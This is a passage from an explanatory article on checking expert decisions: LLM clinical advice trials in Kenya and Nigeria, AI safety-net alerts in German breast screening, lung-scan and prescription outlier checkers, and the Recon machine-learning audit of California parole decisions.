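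Adjustment can reverse a result. In an invented example, clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and more of its officers have the tool.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined because most patients in the tool group attend the clinic where failure is common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

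The real trial had the same imbalance because it assigned the tool to officers without balancing patient numbers at each clinic. The tool group had 1,088 patients from the Zimmerman clinic and 90 from the Pipeline clinic, while the other group had 401 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison was biased against the tool. This is the most likely reason for the reversal, though differences between individual officers may have contributed.

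Neither figure shows an effect. At the other group's failure rate, the tool group would have had about 95 failures instead of 102. With so few failures, chance alone would often produce a bigger gap. The adjusted odds ratio has a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues put the range at 13 fewer to 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. They also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so these aren't 14 separate confirmations.

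The tool may still be useful. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and the results make a benefit that large unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that get better whatever the clinician does. Hospital admissions and deaths would be clearer outcomes, but there were only 31 of them among the patients analysed. Detecting a modest change in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

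### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases, mostly so in 424, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and unsafe and inappropriate in 11. The panel thus judged the advice good in about 92% of the alerts and bad in about 4%.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response clinically justified in only 284 of these 1,000 cases. Because officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses involved following it partly or not at all. The true number is probably higher, since so little of the advice was bad. For serious alerts, the main problem seems to have been that officers responded too little to good advice. Automation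 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would have produced the opposite pattern.

If the officers had information that the panel lacked, their reasons may have been better than these figures suggest. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its ratings measure how often the tool raised false alarms but not how often it missed mistakes.

### A study with a physician in the next room

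Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had the reviewing physicians examine the patients themselves. The examinations took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Their working paper, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, has not been peer reviewed.

Each of 660 patients first saw one of 21 community health workers, who have less training than physicians but are often the main providers of care in rural Nigeria. The study then had four steps:

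1. The health worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a plan, including tests, a diagnosis and prescriptions.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised version. The researchers kept both.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. After reviewing the test results, the physician rated the worker's two plans, without being told which one the worker had written with the model's help.

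This design lets researchers compare two plans for the same patient by the same worker, so differences between clinics or patients can't distort the result as they can in a trial. It also preserves the worker's unaided judgement, which AI Consult's running commentary does not. But every patient received the physician's treatment, so the study can't show how either plan would have affected patients' health.

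In response to the comments, the workers changed the tests for 33% of patients, the diagnosis for 41% and the prescriptions for 54%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower. The uncertainty ranges from a 4-point improvement to a 2-point worsening, so a large benefit is unlikely. Revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a medicine the patient needed (down 2.5 points from 38%) or care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%). They also contained more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8. Diagnoses were missing or wrong just as often as before. These ratings cover only the roughly 450 patients seen after the researchers fixed an early software fault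 that had always put the original plan first.

Prejudice against the model doesn't explain the result. The physicians were slightly better than chance at guessing which plan the worker had revised, but they tended to rate plans higher when they believed the model had influenced them. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the estimates.

Three physicians from a university and teaching hospital in Kano also judged the plans, but only from written notes. Two of them reviewed the plans for each of 59 patients, and like the physicians at the clinics, they didn't know which plan was the original and which was revised. In their view, revision reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw a reduction of 4 points, from 93%, which could easily be chance. The note reviewers thought the revised plan less harmful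 about 38% of the time and the original less harmful 13% of the time. The examining physicians leaned slightly towards the originals.

Abaluck and colleagues chose those 59 patients because the examining physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change after revision, so the size of the improvement can't be generalised to other patients. With so few patients, the examining physicians' ratings are also compatible with an improvement of up to 13 points, so the gap between the two groups of reviewers may be smaller than the difference between the headline figures.

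### Laboratory tests and the workers' choices

Laboratory tests gave a check on the plans that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms and age or sex made them relevant. Health workers had originally planned malaria tests for 54% of patients in this group, although fewer than 3% had malaria, partly because it was the dry season. After the model's comments, they dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In the positive case, the model had advised confirming the result before treating the patient, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

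For the other two conditions, the comments led to more testing. Workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive, although 11% of the patients in this part of the study had anaemia. With so few positives, these yields are very uncertain, but the comments clearly didn't lead workers to many missed cases. The share of patients with a wrong treatment plan for one of the three conditions hardly changed.

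The results were poor partly because much of the advice would have moved the worker's plan away from what a physician would do. The model made almost four suggestions per patient. By the researchers' count, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Suggestions about laboratory tests did worst, with more moving the plan away from the physician's than towards it.

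The workers followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. A designer who relies on clinicians to filter out bad advice is assuming an ability that these workers barely showed. However, a suggestion that departs from the physician's plan isn't always bad, and the researchers used another language model, GPT-5, to classify the suggestions and decide which ones the workers had followed.

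The advice might also have been poor because the workers' notes left out information the model needed. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the worker's description of each patient with the physician's and regenerating the comments. Suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Either the physicians' notes were incomplete too, or the model reached different conclusions from the same facts.

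### Judging a tool by the notes it helped to write

In both countries, people who judged the tool by written notes saw more benefit than people who used another measure. A tool that comments on records can improve the records without improving care. Suppose officers choose the right treatment for 70% of patients, with or without the tool, but their notes give enough detail to support the treatment 60% of the time without it and 80% with it. A reviewer who approves a plan only if the treatment is right and the notes support it will approve 42% of plans without the tool and 56% with it. That is an odds ratio of about 1.76, as large as the improvement in the Kenyan trial, although no patient's treatment has changed.

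In the Kenya trial, even a reviewer who didn't know which officers had the tool might have been rating the model's prose. Korom and colleagues found that officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and the software let them copy the model's suggestions into the record.

But better notes and unchanged outcomes don't prove that care stayed the same. A patient whose officer starts treatment for high blood pressure may avoid a stroke years later, which a 14-day follow-up would miss. Better notes may also help whoever sees the patient next.

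In the Nigerian study, much of the disagreement between the reviewers was about high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to deal with it, and the reviewers who read the notes gave them more credit for doing so than the examining physicians did. The note reviewers had more training and may have understood the long-term risk better. The examining physicians may have known that the patient had come in for something else or was unlikely to keep taking the pills. Abaluck and colleagues leave both explanations open.

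Using a language model to rate the notes can make the problem worse. When Korom and colleagues repeated their analysis using GPT-4.1's ratings instead of the physicians', the estimated reduction in treatment errors rose from 13% to 22%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, so the higher figure isn't obviously wrong. But the officers had been revising their notes to satisfy a similar model from the same company, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the estimate.

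A clinic that wants to know whether its audit tool improves care could ask a second clinician to examine a random sample of patients, including some whose plans the tool passed. The second clinician would write a plan before seeing the first clinician's, then judge the first clinician's draft and revision without knowing which was which. Other reviewers could rate the same plans from the notes alone. If the two sets of ratings agreed, the clinic could rely on the cheaper note reviews for other patients. If they didn't, it could ask the examining clinicians what the notes had left out.

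## Second checks on scans and prescriptions

AI Consult commented throughout each visit, so nobody could tell what the officer would have decided alone. A radiologist's own decision is easier to identify, because it is often a single recorded finding. Software can analyse every scan in the background, wait for the radiologist's finding and raise an alert only if its result differs. Hospitals also run background checks on prescriptions, but these often compare each prescription with what doctors have ordered for similar patients.

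### Alerts that wait for the radiologist

The radiologist reads the scan without seeing the software's result and records it as normal or suspicious. If the radiologist records "normal" and the software rates the scan as highly suspicious, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can then change the finding or keep it. If the two agree, no alert appears.

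The alternative is to show the machine's marks from the start. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) illustrates the danger with a radiologist who sees a lesion in one breast, which the AI has also marked. Satisfied with this finding, the radiologist stops searching and misses a suspicious cluster of calcium specks in the other breast. The article suggests independent second reads by AI as a remedy.

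When radiologists see the tool's result first, researchers also can't tell what the radiologists would have found alone. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), for example, radiologists could see an AI tool's output while they wrote the 650 reports that researchers later compared with that output.

But a check that runs only after a radiologist has read the scan saves no reading time. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes a 2026 study in which software excluded low-risk mammograms and radiologists read only the rest, about a third of the total. Cancer detection and the share of women recalled for more tests both rose by 15%. A hospital short of radiologists may prefer this arrangement, even though nobody checks the scans the software excludes.

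### The safety net in German breast screening

Germany's screening programme covers women aged 50 to 69, and two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied software that adds a "safety net" of delayed alerts to this process. The study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

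| Stage | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group.

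The safety net works in only one direction. It alerts a radiologist who calls a scan normal when the software rates it as suspicious, but not one who finds something suspicious on a scan that the software rates as clearly normal. In the AI group, 8,032 scans of the second kind went to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women scanned, and 20 had cancer. A check in the other direction might have spared up to 1,885 women a needless recall, but it would have put those 20 diagnoses at risk.

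In PRAIM, the software also tagged 59% of the AI group's scans as "normal", and radiologists could see the tag before reading, so the study didn't test delayed alerts alone. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans the software left unclassified. They found cancer in 1.3 of every 10,000 tagged scans, while radiologists in the comparison group, who read without the software, found it in 2.3 of every 10,000 scans with the same rating. These rates come from only 45 cancers, and the groups weren't randomly assigned, but the difference is what one would expect if the tag made some radiologists less careful.

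### What the German comparison leaves open

Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and the "normal" tag influenced their choice. Some read the scans tagged "normal" with the software, then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially couldn't enlarge all four images at once. This left the comparison group with a larger share of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit during data collection and changed their analysis to adjust for which radiologists read a scan and whether the software rated it normal.

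| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More cancers were detected in the AI group, both with and without adjustment. The adjusted increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8%). The claim that this required no extra recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. The adjustment may well be right, since the radiologists who used the software most may recall more women anyway. But if they also chose a viewer based on how difficult a scan looked, some bias would remain. The researchers checked for remaining bias by repeating the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias half as large as the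 reported effect is still possible.

This problem affects the count of 204 cancers less, because each was diagnosed after an alert led a radiologist to change a "normal" finding. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but that is true only if the second radiologist would have missed them too. Still, 204 cancers among 260,739 women is 0.8 per 1,000, which is consistent with the adjusted difference of 1.0.

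Nobody could yet say whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. The researchers planned to look for later cancers over two to three years of follow-up, which should also help show how many of the extra diagnoses benefited the women. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that stays within the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote the study.

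### Background checks on lung scans

Two American health systems have used the same approach for lung scans. Healthcare IT News reported in 2020 that Sutter Health, in northern California, had begun a pilot with the start-up Ferrum Health. In the first 90 days, the software checked 10,000 CT scans for nodules, small growths that can be early lung cancer. It found 83 discrepancies with the radiologists' findings, and radiologists reviewed the flagged scans the same day. The figures come from Sutter and Ferrum, which didn't say how many of the discrepancies were real misses. Sutter's head of imaging said the work was "measurably impacting the population health", but 83 discrepancies aren't enough evidence for that claim.

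Allina Health, based in Minneapolis, also worked with Ferrum. The Star Tribune reported in 2025 that a tool Ferrum had helped Allina choose had found nodules that doctors had missed in five patients. Badrinath Konety, who heads Allina's cancer institute, said its radiologists are right about 99.7% of the time, but that an error rate of 0.3 to 0.4% adds up over 100,000 patients. Five confirmed misses are better evidence than 83 discrepancies, but judging the tool would also require knowing how many scans it checked and how many false alarms it raised.

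### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose radiologists read 100,000 scans, missing a finding in 400 (0.4%) and reading the other 99,600 correctly. A checker that catches 80% of the misses and wrongly flags 1% of the correct readings raises 320 true flags and 996 false ones. Only about one flag in four is right, despite the 1% false-flag rate.

In general, if e is the share of readings with a miss, s the share of misses the checker catches and f the share of correct readings it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

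es / (es + (1 − e)f).

The table keeps s at 80% and f at 1%, and varies the error rate.

| Readings with a miss | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Flags to review per miss caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7% | 13.5 |
| 0.4% | 320 | 996 | 24% | 4.1 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 980 | 62% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 90% | 1.1 |

Checking is worthwhile when the benefit of catching a miss is greater than the burden of one flag multiplied by the number in the last column, plus the cost of running the software. If a flag requires only a two-minute second look, catching a miss takes about 8 minutes of a radiologist's time at an error rate of 0.4%, and 27 minutes at 0.1%. Either is a small amount of time to spend if the miss is a treatable cancer. But if each false flag sends a patient for another scan, about 12 patients have a needless scan for every miss caught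 at the 0.1% error rate, compared with 3 at 0.4%.

Many misses are also harmless. If one missed nodule in 20 is cancer, the 320 true flags include 16 cancers, and radiologists must review 82 flags for each cancer they find. The definition of an error therefore matters as much as the rate. *RadCoT*, a 2026 paper on checking radiology reports, cites overall error and discrepancy rates of 2 to 20%, but these include typing mistakes with little effect on patients.

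When errors are rare, reducing false flags raises the share of correct flags more than catching extra misses does. At an error rate of 0.4% and a false-flag rate of 1%, 29% of flags would be correct if the checker caught every miss. Halving the false-flag rate to 0.5% instead would raise the share to 39%. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program* (2025), the software marked as positive 136 of the 632 scans that radiologists had read as negative. Used as a second check, it would have reopened more than a fifth of the negative scans, in a programme where only 9 of 790 people had lung cancer.

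The 80% catch rate may be optimistic, because the findings radiologists miss tend to be hard to see. *A Systematic Review* of AI for finding lung nodules on chest X-rays (2025) cites a study where software found 69 of 131 nodules (about 53%) that doctors had missed in routine practice. At that rate, the checker in the example would catch about 211 of the 400 misses, and only 17% of its flags would be right. A second check helps most when the machine and the radiologist make different mistakes. In another comparison from the review, the software found 91 nodules that radiologists missed, radiologists found 68 that the software missed, and both missed nodules in 89 patients.

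### Rechecking old scans

Researchers can estimate a checker's value by running it on old scans from patients whose outcomes are known. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The software detected 25% of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings.

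This is good evidence that the software can find cancers that radiologists miss, because the later diagnoses provide outcomes for women whom screening had cleared. But alerts might have spared fewer than a quarter of these women a late diagnosis, because radiologists would have had to accept them, and in Germany they rejected about half. When the researchers ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the scans differed from the earlier ones, and the researchers had to reset the software's threshold. The wrong threshold can easily produce far more false alerts than a hospital planned for.

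*Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* (2026) used software to look for cancer in the spine. The software found malignant lesions in 37 patients before the clinical reports mentioned them. A radiologist could see 25 of the lesions on a second look, but could not identify the other 12 without the software's help. The 37 came from 200 flagged cases, and the researchers excluded the other 163 for reasons they had set in advance. A hospital using the tool would have to deal with all 200 flags, though the excluded cases weren't necessarily false alarms.

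*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026) shows how often a software checker could interrupt radiologists. The software and the radiologists disagreed on 182 cases, or 15.6%, from a period before the radiologists had AI help. The software was wrong in 109 of the study's 1,174 cases. If every disagreement was about whether a fracture was present, the radiologists must have been wrong in at least 73 of the 182, so neither side could safely have served as the standard for the other.

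Some false alarms have simple causes. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (2025), an independent radiologist reviewed disagreements over chest X-rays. Common causes included the shadows of nipples and shoulder blades, and blood vessels seen end-on. A radiologist can dismiss these quickly.

### Prescriptions that are unusual for similar patients

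The German software learned partly from biopsies and later screenings, so its standard didn't depend entirely on radiologists' opinions. There is seldom such a clear test of whether a prescription was right. Several tools therefore use statistics to flag orders that few doctors would have written for a similar patient.

*Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a heart-surgery patient who has taken heparin, a drug that prevents clots, for six days. The patient's platelet count is low and falling, which may be a sign of a life-threatening reaction to the drug. Doctors would typically order a blood test to confirm the reaction, so it is unusual that no one has ordered one.

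The system scores each decision as 1 − P(a | x). If 97% of similar patients got the test, leaving it out has a probability of 3% and a score of 0.97. Because a patient's condition can change within a day, the system recalculates the score from the next morning's record and uses the lower of the two. If the platelet count has recovered and only 40% of such patients would now get the test, the score falls to 0.4.

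Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, evaluated the method on the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. They trained models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006. Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts, with three physicians assigned to each alert. At least two of the three found the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). The share was 66% for alerts about missing laboratory tests, 49% for medicines that doctors had unexpectedly continued and 40% for missing medicines. It rose from 25% for the lowest-scoring alerts to 66% for the highest-scoring.

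These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers chose more high-scoring alerts than a random sample would contain. The reviewers also disagreed a good deal about which alerts were useful. One rejected alert recommended continuing heparin for a patient who had gone back to surgery because of bleeding. The reason for stopping the drug appeared only in the doctors' written notes, which the system didn't use.

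Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017), in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, tested MedAware, a commercial system, on the records of 747,985 outpatients. The system generated 15,693 alerts, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 charts. They judged 75% of the reviewed alerts valid and 75% of the valid ones clinically useful, so about 56% were both, which is close to the result for heart surgery.

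A later evaluation, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), found 79.7% of another sample of MedAware alerts clinically valid. The hospitals' existing rules would not have produced 68.2% of the system's alerts. The estimate that the system could save more than $60 per alert is weaker because it depends on guesses about harm the alerts might have prevented.

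The share of alerts that are valid does not measure how many errors a system misses. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, describes a model that looked for atypical medication orders. Only 35% of the orders it flagged were atypical, and it found 26% of all atypical orders.

Fewer alerts can also mean fewer corrections. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the older rule-based system, and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". If the second figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, total changes fell to about a twelfth of their previous number. That may still be an improvement if most of the old alerts only made doctors more likely to ignore alerts, but a hospital should know which errors it has stopped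 catching.

### Slips and shared habits

A check against usual practice is good at finding slips, because a slip produces an order that few doctors would intend. One heart-surgery patient had taken levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before the operation. The hospital ordered it for one week, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order. Hauskrecht and colleagues' system detected the gap. A birth control prescription for an infant boy would stand out in the same way.

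Some slips can be detected without any norm because they contradict what the expert wrote elsewhere. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (2025) looks for reports that name the wrong side of the body, such as a right shinbone fracture on an X-ray of the left knee. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (2024) describes a system that compares the directions a pharmacy technician enters with those the prescriber wrote. The system flagged 95.1% of a set of mistakes that pharmacists had caught. It would not flag a wrong dose that the prescriber wrote and the technician copied accurately.

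A check against usual practice could catch that wrong dose if it was unusual, but it couldn't catch a mistake that most prescribers make, as in the hospital example. If 1,000 patients with weak kidneys should get half the normal dose of a drug but doctors give 950 of them the full dose, the check alerts the doctors of the 50 patients on the correct dose.

More data won't correct errors that doctors often make. MedGuard, the system in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025), flags a drug when nothing on the patient's chart appears to justify it. It uses pairings of drugs and diagnoses drawn from 1.3 billion prescriptions in Taiwan, so it can recognise legitimate but uncommon uses that a smaller database would miss. But if doctors often prescribed a drug for a condition it doesn't help, that pairing could become part of the standard MedGuard uses to check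 prescriptions.

A written dosing rule would flag the 950 full doses, but someone has to know about the problem and write the rule. It would have caught the lapsed levothyroxine order only if whoever wrote it had thought of that too. Hauskrecht and colleagues therefore propose adding outlier alerts to rules, and substituting them only where no rules exist yet.

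## Checking judges, parole boards and benefits officials

Like prescription checks, tools for checking legal decisions compare each decision either with a written rule or with usual practice. The US Social Security Administration has software that looks for specified errors in draft disability decisions. Some Chinese courts compare draft judgments with earlier ones, and a research project in California set out to find parole refusals that don't fit the parole board's own pattern. Checking judges is more complicated because they are supposed to decide independently, and whoever receives the flags gains some power over the judges.

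### The Recon approach

California's parole board holds about 6,000 hearings a year. Under state law, it must normally grant release and may refuse only if the prisoner poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. In practice, it refuses most people. The 6,061 hearings scheduled in 2019 led to 1,184 grants. A commissioner and a deputy question the prisoner, and the hearing produces a transcript, typically of 100 to 150 pages.

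The parole system reviews grants much more closely than refusals. The governor's office looks at every grant but only a small fraction of refusals. A court can overturn a refusal only if the record contains "no modicum" of evidence that the prisoner is dangerous. Someone who is refused waits 3 to 15 years for another hearing.

*The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) proposes using machine learning to examine the parole board's decisions instead of predicting what prisoners will do. In the first step, reconnaissance, software extracts facts from thousands of transcripts, such as the crime, the years served and the rehabilitation programmes completed, and statistical models show which facts are associated with release. In the second step, reconsideration, another tool looks for individual decisions that depart from the pattern. Suppose the board releases 90% of prisoners who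 have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 programmes and gone five years without a disciplinary report. The tool would flag the refusals in this group for a person to review.

The list of flagged cases is intended for people other than the commissioners who made the decisions. It could go to the board's internal review unit, the governor's office or lawyers who bring appeals. A refusal doesn't become final for 120 days, which leaves time for a second look. A flag means only that the case is unusual, and a reviewer may find that the prisoner's circumstances justified the refusal. Stanford HAI's *A New Direction for Machine Learning in Criminal Law* (2021), a summary of the proposal for policymakers, adds that reconsideration is itself a decision, so the people affected should have a say in whether a machine plays any part in it.

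### Why the two parts belong together

The reconsideration tool uses a statistical norm, so it can't detect a fault that most of the board's decisions share. People often asked Bell and colleagues to drop reconnaissance and build only the reconsideration tool. They refused because that tool alone could entrench racial bias without anyone noticing.

Suppose, for example, that 100 white and 100 Black prisoners have equally good records, and the board releases 90 of the white prisoners and 60 of the Black prisoners. The tool flags a refusal whenever its model gives release a probability of at least 85%. If the model includes race, or facts that stand in for race, the tool flags the 10 refusals of white prisoners and none of the 40 refusals of Black prisoners. If the model has no information about race, it gives everyone a 75% chance of release, and the tool flags nobody. Reconnaissance would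 reveal the gap between 90 and 60 releases. The tool could then use the model that includes race to predict each Black prisoner's chance of release if that prisoner were white. That chance is 90%, so the tool would flag all 40 refusals.

A tool that learns from reviewers' responses will come to favour the facts that most often lead to reversals, and neglect facts that matter greatly in only a few cases. It also can't use a fact that nobody chose to extract. Bell and colleagues therefore want prisoners, lawyers, commissioners and legislators to help choose the facts, and want the developers to publish the list along with the suggestions they rejected. They also want reviewers to examine a random sample of cases from time to time. If the random sample produced more reversals than the flagged cases, the tool would need changing.

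They limit the approach to decisions that call for discretion, leave a record of the relevant facts and can wait for a review. Parole, bail, sentencing and immigration hearings qualify. A police officer's decision to use force doesn't, because nobody can undo it.

### Getting facts out of 35,105 transcripts

Earlier studies of California parole relied on people reading transcripts, so none covered more than about 750 hearings. *Project Recon* (Hong, 2023), a Stanford doctoral thesis, analysed 35,105 transcripts, about five million pages in total. They cover almost every hearing from 2007 to 2019 for people serving life sentences.

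The average transcript has 20,000 words, but most language models of the time could process only 500 to 1,000 at once. For the harder facts, people who knew the parole system wrote keyword rules to find the relevant passages, and a neural network then extracted the answer from them. For example, to identify prisoners with a job offer, the rules searched first for "job offer" near the word "letter", then for looser combinations.

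Hong measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted answers that are right with the share of true answers that the software finds. A perfect score is 1. The software scored at least 0.80 on each of four difficult facts: the psychologist's risk rating, the date of the last disciplinary report, education and job offers. Trained human readers scored an estimated 0.85 on the risk rating, 0.83 on job offers and 0.79 on disciplinary reports, so the software was roughly as reliable as they were. Most of its mistakes came from misleading words nearby. In one transcript, it recorded the victim's level of education as the prisoner's.

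Commissioners' descriptions of a hearing can depend on what they decided, which is a problem with the simpler method of having them fill in a form afterwards. In one case, a commissioner who refused parole said that the prisoner disputed part of the offence. At a later hearing, another commissioner granted the same prisoner parole and said that the prisoner did not dispute it, although the prisoner's account hadn't changed.

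### What went with release

Hong's main analysis used 34,993 hearings with a known result and 22 facts about each. It estimated how much the odds of release changed with each fact when the other facts stayed the same.

| Fact about the hearing | Odds of release multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Prisoner hired a private lawyer | 2.11 |
| Commissioner's past grant rate 10 percentage points higher | 1.41 |
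| Prisoner had a job offer | 1.38 |
| One more year since the last disciplinary report | 1.02 |
| District attorney attended | 0.69 |
| Psychologist's risk rating one step higher | 0.48 |
| Victim or victim's representative attended | 0.42 |

Some of the largest differences in the odds of release are tied to things the prisoner can't control. A commissioner at the 10th percentile for past release rate had released 4.8% of the people they heard, and one at the 90th percentile had released 34.4%. With the other facts equal, the odds of release were 2.8 times as high with the more lenient commissioner.

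New York's bail courts assigned cases almost at random, but California did not, so some commissioners may have heard stronger cases in ways the 22 facts don't capture. Hong accounted for the non-random assignment and still found more variation than expected. Like a noise audit, this finding doesn't show which commissioners were right.

With the other facts equal, the odds of release for Latino prisoners were 0.91 times those for white prisoners. For Black prisoners the figure was 0.95, a difference that could be due to chance. In one place the thesis gives 0.55 for Latino prisoners, but that is hard to reconcile with its results table or with three re-runs of the analysis, which gave figures between 0.89 and 0.98.

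Race may have made more difference than these small gaps suggest, because the main analysis holds the psychologist's rating constant, and Black prisoners tended to get higher risk ratings than white prisoners with otherwise similar records. If the ratings are biased, this analysis hides the bias. Hong also ran a version that kept only the part of the rating that race and the other facts didn't predict. In that version, the figure for Black prisoners fell to 0.84, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

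Legal representation raises the same problem. Black and Latino prisoners were about half as likely as white prisoners to have a private lawyer, even after allowing for other facts. Private lawyers spoke nearly twice as many words as board-appointed lawyers and used most of the 17 legal terms on an expert's list more often. The words most typical of appointed lawyers included "um" and "inaudible", the transcriber's note for unintelligible speech.

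That contrast suggests prisoners with appointed lawyers got a weaker defence, but 2.11 probably overstates the effect of a private lawyer. Prisoners with job offers and commendations from prison staff were more likely to hire one, and someone with a good chance of release has more reason to pay. Hong describes the analysis as showing what predicts parole, without establishing causes.

A model may predict a parole board's decisions well but misdescribe how the board makes them. Bell and colleagues built two decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, from the same sample of hearings. The first question in one tree was whether the psychologist had rated the prisoner low-risk, while the first in the other was about disciplinary reports in the last five years. The trees predicted decisions about equally well, so their accuracy could not show which better described what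 mattered most to the board.

Transcripts of parole hearings contain nearly everything said, so they leave out less of what the commissioner knew than the records used to audit doctors and bail judges do. But they don't show a prisoner's manner or tone of voice, and the board sometimes considers confidential material.

### What became of the project

The researchers first had to sue for part of their data. California's prisons department released the transcripts but withheld prisoners' race, which delayed the work for about nine months until a court ordered disclosure in 2020. A board official also asked the team to drop a researcher who had earlier found evidence of racial disparity, and suggested the board's own general counsel as a replacement, but the team declined. Bell and colleagues warn that an agency that controls the data can use that control to shape an audit of itself, and they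 call for stronger public-records laws.

The team carried out reconnaissance but only planned reconsideration. In 2021 it wrote that the technology for reconsideration was not fully developed, and in 2023 Hong still listed reconsideration as a next step, noting that several thousand of the people in the data were in prison. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Equity in Parole-Release Decisions* describes a follow-up study, for which the foundation awarded $75,000 to AJ Alvero, Ryan Sakoda, Bell and Jake Searcy to analyse transcripts from 2007 to the present. The study's stated aim is to understand how the board decides, so it is also reconnaissance. Nobody has yet shown that the flags would identify refusals that reviewers want to reverse.

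### Insight and disability benefits

The Social Security Administration uses a different kind of check. An American who is refused disability benefits can ask for a hearing before one of the agency's administrative law judges. The judge must decide what the claimant can still do despite their condition, and whether there are jobs they could do. Staff often draft the judge's written decision. A claimant who loses can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and then to a federal court, and either may send the case back if the decision was badly reasoned.

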